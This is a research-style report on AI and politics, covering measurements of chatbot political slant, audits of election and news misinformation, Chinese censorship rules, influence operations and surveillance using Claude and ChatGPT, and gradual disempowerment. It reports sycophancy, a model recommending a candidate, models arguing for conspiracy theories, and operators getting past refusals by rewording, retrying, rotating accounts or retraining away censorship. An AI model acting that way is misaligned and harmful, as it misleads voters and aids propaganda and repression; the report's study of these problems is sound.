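Political slant comes at least partly from post-training. Potter and colleagues found in 2024 that LLMs preferred the Democratic presidential nominee to the Republican one, and that this preference was stronger after instruction tuning. Raters' views, the guidelines they follow and the examples that developers choose could all explain the shift, and companies publish too little for outsiders to separate their effects. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues found that closed commercial models were markedly more culturally progressive than models with public weights. According to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), the standing instructions that developers give a model before each conversation can also noticeably change how balanced its answers are.

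Models give wrong election information because their training data ends months before an election, and voting rules differ by state and often change. Web search can supply newer pages, but some are outdated or unreliable. Refusals come from a company's caution or, in China, from the law.

### Questionnaires that force a choice

Researchers first tested models with questionnaires written for people. The most popular is the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements to agree or disagree with and places the respondent on an economic axis and a social one. In most studies, models scored left of center.

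Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) showed in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* that those positions depended on how the questions were asked. Most earlier studies had forced the model to pick one of the test's options. Models gave substantively different answers when they were free not to choose. Their answers also changed with the method of forcing and with small changes in wording, and changed again when the questions were open-ended.

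*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the test by citing Rozado, who found that models leaned in the same direction on many questionnaires. Both findings can be true, since a model may lean in a consistent direction even if its exact position is unstable. But users rarely ask a chatbot to rate 62 statements, so even a stable result is weak evidence about the answers they usually get.

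A single left-right score can also hide a more complicated pattern. When Sakhawat and colleagues had models label news articles, the models often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning, which would be unexpected if they simply had a left-wing viewpoint. The models correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content.

### Ratings by Democrats and Republicans

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked 10,007 Americans to judge the slant of answers that 24 models from eight companies gave to 30 political questions. The readers made 180,126 evaluations without seeing the models' names. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favored Democratic views. Both groups saw Google's models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the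 most slanted. On 18 of the 30 questions, readers saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business.

The strongest part of this evidence is that the parties agree, so the result isn't just Republican suspicion of technology companies. An accurate answer can seem slanted to someone who dislikes the facts, but the researchers say their topics mostly involve trade-offs between values, which facts cannot settle. The study is from early 2025, and companies have since replaced most of the models.

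### OpenAI's test

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. On immigration, for example, one version complains of "racist border militarization" and another of an invasion. GPT-5 grades each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1, looking for five faults:

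- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's view
- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side
- refusing to answer without a good reason

GPT-4o scored 0.107 and o3, an older reasoning model, scored 0.138. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Neutral questions produced little bias and charged questions a moderate amount. Charged liberal questions produced more bias than charged conservative ones. Some of this bias is sycophancy, where the model adopts the user's stance, rather than a fixed political leaning.

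OpenAI also applied the method to real traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That total includes responses about unrelated subjects, such as recipes, homework and computer code. If 1% of responses concerned politics, up to 1% of those could show signs of bias. The test also left out answers that rely on web search, which many questions about current politics need.

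### A pair of prompts from opposite sides

Anthropic's test compares two answers instead of scoring each one alone. Suppose one prompt asks for a persuasive essay on why the Democrats' health policy is better, and the other asks for the same essay about the Republicans'. The model might write 600 words for the Democrats, with four pieces of evidence, but only 250 words for the Republicans, with one piece of evidence and a closing paragraph about what critics say.

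Either essay might look acceptable by itself, but the pair fails on even-handedness because the essays differ in depth and in the strength of their evidence. The test separately scores whether the model acknowledges opposing views and whether it refuses requests. The model acknowledged an opposing view in one of its two answers and refused neither request. Two equally thin essays could have passed on even-handedness, since the test measures equal treatment more than quality.

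Anthropic ran 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics in November 2025, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge.

| Model | Even-handedness | Tested with its standing instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Yes |

The last column matters because GPT-5 might have done better with the instructions it has in ChatGPT. The top four scores are too close to rank. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views most often, but in only 46% of its answers.

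Using a Claude model to judge Claude models is a weakness, so Anthropic repeated part of the test with GPT-5 as the judge. The two judges agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human raters in a similar exercise. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the judges disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer was polite and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. Llama's low score therefore depends partly on whether an evasive answer counts as unequal treatment.

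In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95% and Sonnet 4.6 scored 96%, according to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026). Scores this high leave little room to show further progress, but when Anthropic later released Opus 4.8, it reported that the model was substantially more likely than Opus 4.7 to acknowledge opposing perspectives. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) repeats the company's aim of neutrality but gives no new scores.

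Each company designed its own test, and the two score different things. A model that flattered liberals and conservatives equally would do badly on OpenAI's test but could do well on Anthropic's. Both tests use single exchanges and focus on American politics. Anthropic published its prompts and grading instructions, so outsiders can at least rerun its test. Anthropic's finding that Google's model was more balanced than OpenAI's matches what readers in Westwood and colleagues' study thought, although the models and methods were different.

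### Whether a slant moves users

Potter and colleagues had 935 registered US voters discuss the presidential candidates with Claude 3, Llama 3 or GPT-4 over five exchanges, without telling the models to persuade them. The Democratic nominee's lead among the participants grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. This is a before-and-after comparison, so some of the change may be ordinary drift in opinion.

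Fisher and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 299 Democrats and Republicans to discuss little-known political topics with a liberal, conservative or neutral model. Participants moved toward the model's slant, even when it went against their own party. The topics were obscure and the slant was deliberate, so an ordinary chatbot probably has a smaller effect on familiar issues. The eight-week trial of covert arguments about basic income also suggests that a slight political slant has little effect on users who seldom bring up politics.

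### Wrong answers about voting

de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, tested six models for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organization, in June 2026. They asked each model 15 ordinary voter questions about each of ten US states, in English and Spanish, and compared the answers with official sources. Web search was on.

In English, 71% of the answers were accurate and complete. Another 16% were correct but left out something a voter needed, such as a deadline or a form of identification. The remaining 12% were outdated or wrong, and these are the most likely to keep someone from casting a valid vote. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for Election Day. DeepSeek V4 Pro relied on past election cycles in 20% of its answers.

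GPT-5.5 did best, with 89% of its answers accurate and complete, followed by Gemini 3.5 Flash with 84%. With 150 questions per model, the 95% intervals are roughly 84–94% and 78–90%, so the order of these two is uncertain. The other four models scored between 61% and 66%, too far behind the top two for the gap to be due to chance.

Every model did worse in Spanish. The share of accurate and complete answers fell to 55%, and the share of outdated or wrong ones rose to 18%, so a voter asking in Spanish was about one and a half times as likely to get an answer that could mislead them.

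These rates are probably higher than the national average, because de la Fuente and colleagues picked states with recent rule changes, lawsuits or controversies. They also asked each question only once and accessed five of the six models through developer interfaces, which may lack the election safeguards of the consumer apps.

Another audit, States United's *AI and Elections* (2026), found no factual errors in 402 answers from ChatGPT and Google AI in early 2026. In autumn 2025, 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google AI's had contained an error. The improvement may be smaller than these figures suggest, because the later round covered three states instead of six. During that round, Google also began answering many election questions with only a list of links, which made no claims that could be false. At least 79 of the 402 answers were of this kind.

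States United also found that correct answers were often incomplete. ChatGPT left out declared candidates in 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor, mostly because Arizona's large field kept changing. Its answers about candidates relied heavily on Wikipedia.

Audits that combine several faults produce higher failure rates. Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news and found that 90% of their answers on elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Nearly 36% contained at least one factual error. The 36% figure is more useful to a voter, because the 90% figure includes correct answers with poor sources.

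Models handle election myths much better than election procedures. In an August 2026 study by the Brennan Center for Justice, testers posed as people sympathetic to theories about rigged machines and fake ballots and kept pressing the chatbots. Every chatbot disputed every theory. However, the center's Lawrence Norden confirmed in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, that a third of the answers contained a factual error and a third had broken or misleading citations. The myths are old and widely rebutted online, while a county's new rule for returning a mail ballot may appear on only one web page.

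Chatbots' election answers seem to have become more accurate since 2024, when testers for Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* rated about half of them inaccurate. One inaccurate answer, from Meta's Llama 2, was that Californians could vote by text message.

### Wrong answers about the news

The largest test of how chatbots answer news questions comes from the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. In 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated about 3,000 answers by ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers. Poor sourcing was the most common (31%), and 20% had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated facts. The broadcasters have an interest in showing that chatbots misuse their work, but the problems were similar across countries and languages.

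NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of its tests in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026). Over the same year, the chatbots went from declining 31% of questions to declining none, so part of the increase came from answering questions they had previously avoided. NewsGuard builds its prompts around known falsehoods and words some of them to elicit a false answer, so the 35% rate does not apply to ordinary questions.

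### Chatbots as voting advisers

According to Tech Policy Press, nearly 5% of voters in the United Kingdom asked a chatbot whom to vote for before the local elections in May, and one in ten Dutch citizens planned to do so before the parliamentary election of October 2025. A slanted or wrong answer matters more when people use it directly to decide their vote.

The Dutch data protection authority tested four chatbots shortly before that election. It gave them the views of typical supporters of each party and asked which party fitted best. In 56% of cases, the chatbots' first choice was either Geert Wilders's far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks–PvdA. Some centrist parties hardly ever came up, even when the views matched theirs exactly. A left-right bias score would not have shown this fault, since errors toward both ends could cancel out.

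The advice may also depend on who asks. Three researchers who study this at US universities told the New York Times that it was too early to draw firm conclusions about bias, but that voters should not treat AI as a neutral source (Hsu, in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*).

### Subjects that a government forbids

Chinese rules in force since August 2023 require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that could undermine state power. To test compliance, a 2024 technical standard requires developers to keep at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second, so a model that avoided every question about China would fail.

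Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu compared models from China, including DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot, with models from OpenAI and Meta on 145 questions about Chinese politics. The Chinese models refused more often, gave shorter answers and made more factual errors. The differences were smaller on less sensitive questions, so a general lack of ability is unlikely to explain them.

Chinese and foreign models both refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the model's origin mattered more than the language of the question. If censored Chinese websites were the only cause, asking in English should remove most of the problem. The problem persisted, which suggests that developers also trained the models to refuse or filtered their answers. Filters are easier to avoid than trained refusals. In early 2025, people who ran DeepSeek's R1 on their own computers got answers to some questions that the company's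 app blocked. But the downloaded model still avoided other topics, and the American company Perplexity retrained it on about 300 of them to remove the censorship.

Users who get a refusal at least learn that something is off limits, which they don't learn from a short answer that repeats the official account. Counting refusals also won't detect such answers.

### Official sources and refusals to recommend

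Referring voters to their election office is the simplest remedy for wrong answers about voting procedures. States United found that ChatGPT mentioned a state election website in 88.2% of its answers about polling places but in only 33.6% of its other answers. Polling places depend on where a user lives, which ChatGPT has no way to determine, so it can do little except refer the user elsewhere. Developers could require the same referral in answers about registration and deadlines.

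By October 2026, ChatGPT was showing links to official sources and voting information from Democracy Works, a nonprofit that compiles it with election officials. Claude displays a banner that links to the same group's TurboVote service. The audits above did not test either measure, so their effect on accuracy is unknown. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.7 searched the web for 92% of questions about the midterms and Sonnet 4.6 for 95%. Searching does not guarantee a correct answer, since the models tested by de la Fuente and colleagues could also search.

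A chatbot built only for voters may do better. Before the 2024 election, researchers tested one that drew on vetted sources in a study of 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) reports that users found it unbiased, were more inclined to vote and felt more positive about supporters of the other party. The voting result reflects only stated intentions, and users' trust in the guide does not prove that it is accurate.

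The Dutch authority wants chatbots to stop giving voting advice. Companies' current training does not reliably prevent it. Anthropic rewards Claude for not taking partisan stances, yet The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Claude advised voting for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over a rival before this year's Los Angeles mayoral primary. Strict refusal also has drawbacks. OpenAI counts refusing a political question without good reason as a form of bias, and a voter facing a long ballot may have no other help. Setting out the candidates' positions on the issues a voter cares about, with sources, would keep most of the benefit of voting advice without recommending a candidate.

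Instructing a model to be neutral is easy and has some support as a way to reduce slant on issues. In the study by Westwood and colleagues, this instruction made answers seem less left-leaning, particularly to Republicans. Anthropic also rewards its model during training for answers that would not identify it as liberal or conservative. It has not published a comparison of models with and without this training, so the size of the effect is unclear.

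### The federal neutrality rules

In July 2025 President Trump ordered US agencies to buy only LLMs that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order applies only to federal purchases. In guidance issued in December 2025, the White House budget office asked vendors mainly for documentation and a way for users to report bad answers.

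The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogma it is meant to exclude, so critics see it as taking a side. Hall objects in *AI's Political Architecture* that the administration had not explained how to measure bias or how to avoid sliding into censorship. The order is much narrower than the Chinese rules, which apply to every public chatbot, but a company that wants government contracts still has a reason to please whoever holds office.

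The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* makes this charge against Anthropic, citing a training principle about respecting "traditional values and institutions". Anthropic says such principles date to early 2024, before Trump returned to office, which weakens the charge. Its decision to publish the neutrality results in November 2025, during the administration's campaign against "woke AI", is easier to explain as a response to pressure.

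### Whether a neutral answer exists

Any answer to a political question leaves things out and uses words that can favor one side. "Estate tax" and "death tax" are the same tax, but each name suits a different side. The political center also varies by place, so an answer about health insurance that seems moderate in Texas may seem extreme in Denmark. Giving both sides equal space isn't neutral when the evidence favors one of them, as it does on who won the 2020 election. Fisher and colleagues conclude in another 2025 paper that true political neutrality is impossible for AI, though they think developers can approximate it.

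The reply is that neutrality can be a matter of degree. Democrats and Republicans could agree that one answer is more slanted than another even if they disagree about what a perfect answer would be. Paired prompts test whether a model treats opposite requests alike, which doesn't require defining the political center. Anthropic requires factual accuracy as well as equal treatment, and asks for several perspectives only where people lack a factual or moral consensus.

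That rule works for most questions, but someone must decide which questions are settled. Official sources are an obvious standard for facts about elections, but even they can fail. Norden says many of the broken links in the Brennan Center's study led to federal pages that the current administration had taken down. He does not know what chatbots should do if a formerly trusted agency publishes false information.

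Another approach is to give up on one neutral model and let people choose among several with known leanings, as they do with newspapers. Hall thinks this could be healthy, but warns that it could instead give a few billionaires control of political information. The approach also depends on people consulting more than one model, and many would probably use only the one that agrees with them.

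## Propaganda, repression and citizens' loss of influence

Governments, parties and hired agencies use LLMs to write propaganda and to watch their critics. Some researchers also fear that states that rely on AI will gradually need their citizens less and therefore listen to them less.

### What a propagandist gains

An LLM lets a few people write what used to take a large staff, including in languages that none of them speak. It can rewrite one news story for readers on opposite sides of an issue and reply to people who comment on it. Fake accounts were often easy to spot because they repeated the same sentences, but a model can write in a different style for each account. Propagandists can also publish web pages mainly so that chatbots will find them and repeat their claims.

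Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that used Claude. In several, existing newsrooms run by people used the model for sub-editing. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, used it to turn local news, polls and opposition posts into Russian-language articles. A Russian-run operation at a radio station in the Central African Republic used Claude to draft contracts that required staff to be loyal to Russia. The operators also scored staff members' articles and asked Claude which staff to keep and which to dismiss.

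### How far the campaigns reached

Companies rate these operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (one community on one platform) to 6. Category 3 means that content spread through several communities on several platforms, and category 4 that it reached mainstream media. These are six of Anthropic's nine cases:

| Operation | What it produced | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Posts praising a Kenyan minister | Batches of 50 tweets | 1 |
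| News network run by a French advertising agency | 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, on about 70 fake news sites | 2 |
| Commercial election platform aimed at Malaysia | About 1,000 fake accounts and a fake news site | 2 |
| Fake news favoring the Awami League in Bangladesh | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories | 3 |
| Three Iranian state institutions | Campaign plans, manuals and posts in six languages | 3 |
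| Radio station in the Central African Republic | Daily broadcasts and Telegram posts | 4 |

The French network's thousands of articles drew little visible response. The radio station reached furthest because it already had an FM frequency and listeners.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) shows the same pattern. Two campaigns with small followings on social media reached the low end of category 4 because news websites in Argentina and Africa published their articles. In another case, a Russian-linked user had ChatGPT write seven posts at once, and six different accounts on X published one each. Views ranged from 57, for an account with 827 followers, to over 150,000, for an account with more than 600,000. This suggests that an account's existing audience affects reach far more than who or what wrote the text, although there were only six posts, their wording differed,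 and this was not a controlled test.

AI may also play only a small part in a campaign. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a supposed research institute that ranked countries by "sovereignty" in a way that favored Russia. ChatGPT wrote posts promoting the institute, but its website relied on the older tactic of copying other people's work, which accounted for 34 of the 36 articles that OpenAI checked.

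The European Union's diplomatic service detected 540 incidents of foreign information manipulation in 2025, according to China Observers' *Europe's Awakening to the FIMI Challenge*. The European Strategic Autonomy Monitor (2026) reports that about 27% of them involved AI-generated content. This figure measures how often propagandists use AI, but not whether AI made their campaigns more effective.

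The low ratings are only partly reassuring. Anthropic shut down some operations before they could build an audience, and it cannot see campaigns that run on downloaded models. The most careful operators are the least likely to appear in such reports. The Breakout Scale measures where content spread, so even a category 4 campaign may not have changed anyone's mind.

The companies that publish these reports have interests of their own. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two campaigns, both probably Chinese, one of which claimed that data centers raise families' electricity bills. OpenAI found no meaningful spread beyond that campaign's own accounts. But OpenAI has a stake in this debate because it needs data centers. Many Americans make the same complaint for their own reasons, and it is not false just because fake accounts repeated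 it.

### AI personas that work together

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science*, Schroeder and colleagues (2026) warn of swarms of AI personas that would be more capable than today's fake accounts. Each persona would keep a stable identity and remember its earlier conversations. The personas would join online communities, try out messages, learn from the reactions and coordinate with little human supervision. The main danger is false consensus. People judge what is normal partly by how many others seem to believe it, so a member of a local forum might change her mind because twenty apparent neighbors agree, without knowing that one operator controls all twenty accounts.

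Some of what the paper forecasts already exists. Anthropic (2025) reported on a paid service that used Claude to run more than 100 political bot accounts. Claude also decided how the accounts should engage with others, and the operation reached tens of thousands of real accounts, according to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025). In a 2026 case that Anthropic linked to the MEK, an Iranian exile group, several people shared an AI agent with long-term memory. The agent studied about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and then held live conversations with his contacts in his style. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realize that an AI was involved.

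Skeptics reply that the scarce resource is attention, not content, which is also Simon's view of political chatbots. A Chinese campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, is evidence for this. OpenAI says the campaign was part of an effort involving at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. Yet the campaign's YouTube videos that OpenAI found had single-digit views, and its most popular meme on the art site Pixiv had 108. More fluent text would not have helped much if so few people saw it.

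The objection is strong against fears of mass persuasion but weaker when the targets are small groups or individuals. Someone who impersonates a friend already has the target's attention, and harassment does not need a wide audience. The Chinese operators claimed to have filed thousands of complaints about one dissident's posts on X. X did restrict his account, but OpenAI could not confirm that the complaints were the reason.

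### Claims planted for chatbots

The Pravda network, a Moscow-based group of websites, published 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to NewsGuard, as reported by Nukta. In March 2025, NewsGuard found that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers. Meduza (2025) reports that another watchdog, the American Sunlight Project, thought the network's articles were written mainly for AI systems rather than human readers, a tactic known as "LLM grooming".

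A planted claim can reach a chatbot's answer through its training data or through a web search. Claims found by searching are easier to keep out, because a company can immediately block known propaganda sites from the chatbot's search results. Removing a claim that a model has learned usually requires further training.

NewsGuard also built this test around known falsehoods, so the 33% rate does not apply to ordinary questions. It also does not show that planting worked, because the rate in NewsGuard's broader test that August was similar (35%), and planted claims did not clearly succeed more often than other falsehoods. This comparison is rough because the two tests used different claims.

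A simpler explanation is that chatbots repeat propaganda when reliable sources have written little about the subject. If a false story concerns a small town and no newspaper has covered it, a search may return only the pages where it originated. In that case, publishing millions of propaganda articles on well-covered subjects would achieve little, and good reporting on neglected subjects would help.

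### AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms

Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, reports that this spending was more than 3,000 times the amount spent in the 2024 election cycle, and that 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. The multiple is so large because campaigns spent so little on such ads in 2024, less than about $62,000 by these figures.

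The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, counts any ad that AI "generated or enhanced", from deepfakes, which show people doing or saying things they never did, to ads with minor AI touches. It finds the ads through news reports, AI disclaimers and its own viewing, so it misses those in which nobody noticed the AI. *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026) lists 164 ads and just under $80 million in spending by early September. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reports 220 ads and at least $137 million by mid-October, or about $620,000 per ad.

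The covert networks mostly failed to reach voters for free, but the campaigns paid to show them these ads. Many people therefore probably saw AI-generated content, but the spending does not measure how it affected them. Ten days before the vote, Dale Leal (2026) wrote in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that the electoral impact was yet to be seen. Researchers cannot determine that impact from the election results either, because the candidates who used AI differed from the others in party, money and district. To isolate the effect, they would have to randomly assign voters to see either an AI-generated ad or a conventional one with the same message.

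FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* argues that some of these ads could hurt the candidates who use them because Americans distrust AI. But distrust of AI in general is weak evidence of how viewers will react to an ad they do not recognize as AI-generated.

### Surveillance with fewer people

Propaganda fails if nobody pays attention, but surveillance works best when its targets do not notice. Anthropic found that state-linked users in China, Iran and Mali had used Claude to build surveillance tools or to analyze what those tools collected:

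- In China, an intelligence office for religious affairs that once had many teams of analysts shrank to a single office, which produced thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant.
- In Iran, a security unit ran an analysis of 155,216 tweets and named 39 opposition and diaspora accounts.
- In Mali, one consultant used Claude to design a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. At the consultant's request, the part that writes a dossier on any phone number did not require a warrant.

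Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says that AI makes such surveillance cheaper and more efficient without fundamentally changing whom governments target (Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026)). But cost has limited how many people a state can watch. If an investigation takes a few minutes instead of a week of an analyst's time, the state can be less selective and also investigate people it barely suspects.

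Protest organizers are rare, so most of the people a classifier flags as organizers will be flagged wrongly, as also happens in searches of chat logs for rare harms. Police may interrogate these citizens, and a government that wants to frighten people may not mind the errors.

### Whether models help when asked

In *SocialHarmBench*, Pandey, Le and colleagues (2025) sent eight models 585 harmful political requests, such as one for a poster campaign that equates dissent with treason. An automated judge decided whether each answer fulfilled the request. The table shows the share of requests that five of the models fulfilled when the researchers made no attempt to defeat their safeguards. The last column is the average across all seven categories in the test, weighted by the number of requests in each.

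| Model | Censorship | Propaganda | Surveillance | Published overall rate | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.4% | 5.4% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.7% | 17.6% | 10.0% | 6.1% | 9.7% |
| GPT-4o | 8.0% | 20.3% | 16.0% | 6.8% | 10.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.9% | 16.2% | 36.0% | 12.5% | 20.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 44.3% | 59.5% | 36.0% | 27.7% | 42.8% |

The published overall rates are inconsistent with the category rates. Mistral's overall rate is lower than its rate in every one of the seven categories, which is impossible for an average. The weighted averages are probably more accurate. A second automated judge put Claude's rate at 4.2% and Qwen's at 18.4%. Claude complied least by every measure, but the often-quoted 0.8% is lower than the detailed results suggest.

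All of these models are now old, and newer ones are not always stricter. In the 2026 experiments by Costello and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 argued for conspiracy theories when told to, while GPT-5.2 usually refused.

The test also leaves out requests that could have an innocent purpose, because Pandey and colleagues wanted clear cases. Propagandists and security services often make such requests, asking for a translation, a shorter headline or a repair to a database, so a model could score 0% on this benchmark and still be very useful to a secret police force. Anthropic reports that Claude refused the Iranian units' explicit requests for profiling and propaganda but helped with much of the software behind the surveillance.

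### Refusals, bans and labels

Refusals stop some of the worst requests but rarely a whole campaign. In the Central African Republic, Claude refused to name real people as militants, an accusation that could have led security forces to act against them. The operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. Claude also refused a Chinese police user's request for a report on "stability maintenance", but the user tried again and got guidance that named ten private citizens for "control", which can include coercive questioning. In the Takaichi case, ChatGPT declined to help plan the campaign, and two weeks later the same user asked it to polish a report on the campaign's progress. OpenAI concluded that the operation had gone ahead without its model.

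Stricter refusals would also hinder journalists and human rights groups, who translate propaganda and compile information about officials for their own work. Companies can instead look at an account's behavior over many sessions, which reveals a purpose that no single request does.

Banning an account has similar limits. The operator in Bangladesh went through 29 Claude accounts. Mali's surveillance system runs on local models, so Anthropic's ban stopped the design work but not the system. Klein says that some users have moved to open-source models. Bans are more effective when companies share information. Anthropic found the Kenyan operation after OpenAI passed on a tip about a repeat offender on OpenAI's platform. Social media companies can also remove accounts. The Chinese user reported that within days they took down almost 200 of the accounts attacking Takaichi. That may help explain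 why so few people saw the posts, although nobody knows how many would have seen them otherwise.

Provenance marks are signals that a developer attaches to an AI-generated file or hides in it so that others can check its origin. They can help honest publishers prove where a picture came from. They are much less useful against people who want to deceive, since the operators in these reports already removed metadata and edited out signs of machine writing. A file without a mark may still be AI-generated, because many tools do not add one.

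Disclosure rules for AI political ads have a gap in the United States. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that more than 70% of AI campaign videos had no disclosure. In *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, Ridout and Franz (2026) blame a patchwork of state laws. *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (Axios, 2026) reports that Democrats wanted to require disclosure if they won back Congress.

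A label may not make an ad less persuasive, since labels on AI-written messages did not. Viewers could still learn from it that a candidate never said the words in a video, which is a good enough reason to require one. But labeling rules bind only advertisers whom the authorities can identify, so they would not stop a covert foreign network.

### States that need their citizens less

None of these measures addresses the harm that Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that people could lose influence over the institutions that govern them without a coup, a propaganda campaign or an AI that seeks power. (This is different from the disempowerment that Sharma and colleagues looked for in chats, where one person hands judgment to a model.)

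In their argument, governments serve people partly because of elections and courts, and partly because a state needs its people as workers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can strike, refuse to pay or disobey orders. If AI does these jobs more cheaply, governments and companies will replace people one decision at a time, and each decision may look sensible. Citizens then lose the bargaining power that came from being needed.

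Suppose a government raises 60% of its revenue from taxes on wages. A strike by half the workforce threatens 30% of its revenue, which few governments could ignore. If AI companies later provide 90% of the revenue and wages only 10%, the same strike threatens 5%. The government may also have fewer police officers who could refuse to break up the strike.

Kulveit and colleagues add that losses of influence in one area make it harder to resist losses in another. Companies that no longer depend on workers or ordinary customers have more money to influence politics, and AI-made media can shape what voters want. People's votes and spending could both lose influence at once, making it harder to correct the economy through voting or put pressure on the state through spending.

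The first premise is that AI can replace most of the people a state relies on. States still depend heavily on human work, but the surveillance cases are early examples of replacement in the area where it may matter most. The Chinese office no longer needs many teams of analysts, any of whom might have leaked a file or quietly done a bad job. Claude refused some requests, but a government can switch to a model that does not.

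The second premise is that states which need their citizens less will listen to them less. Countries that live on oil revenue are the closest test, because their governments depend less on taxing people. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil-rich countries tended to be less democratic. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over long periods, reported in 2011 that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway stayed democratic after it struck oil, perhaps because its institutions were already strong. The effect of oil may therefore depend on the institutions a country has before the revenue arrives. Oil states are an imperfect comparison, though, because even they need human soldiers and officials.

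Critics also point out that democracies look after many people whose work they do not need, such as pensioners and people with severe disabilities, so votes, laws and moral beliefs evidently offer some protection. Defenders can answer that these groups have working relatives who vote and pay taxes, and that nobody has tested how long such protections last when almost no one's work is needed.

Another objection is that voters would see the change coming and could respond by taxing AI companies, sharing the proceeds and using AI to monitor officials. If AI systems did what people wanted, people could also ask them to protect human influence. On this view, the main dangers are AI that disobeys and small groups that seize power, and a gradual loss of influence adds little further danger.

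The best answer to this objection is that countries compete. A country that keeps people in jobs that AI does better may fall behind its rivals, so each country has a reason to replace its workers even if all would prefer not to. An AI that faithfully serves one government does not solve this problem, although a treaty might.

The argument is plausible, but nobody has shown that the process is under way or that it would be irreversible. Kulveit and colleagues call for ways to measure how much influence people still have. Governments already publish some relevant figures, such as the share of revenue that comes from taxes on wages and the number of people employed in the police and the army. A fall in these figures would show that the state needed its citizens less, though it would not prove that they had lost influence.

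## How assessments lead to company limits and laws

A test can show that a model flatters users or promotes conspiracy theories, but the result alone does not oblige anyone to act. A company will hold back a model only if someone has decided which results are unacceptable, someone runs the test before release, and the result reaches a person with the authority and duty to stop the launch. OpenAI had no such procedure for sycophancy when it released the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025.

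OpenAI does have such a procedure for cyberattacks. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. Staff test major new models against these levels and report to a group of senior employees, the Safety Advisory Group, which recommends safeguards. The company's leadership then decides, overseen by a board committee. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level needs them even during development. In September 2026, Astra became the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the model required stronger safeguards because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems.

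The framework tracks only biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, so flattery or political persuasion cannot trigger this procedure, however severe.

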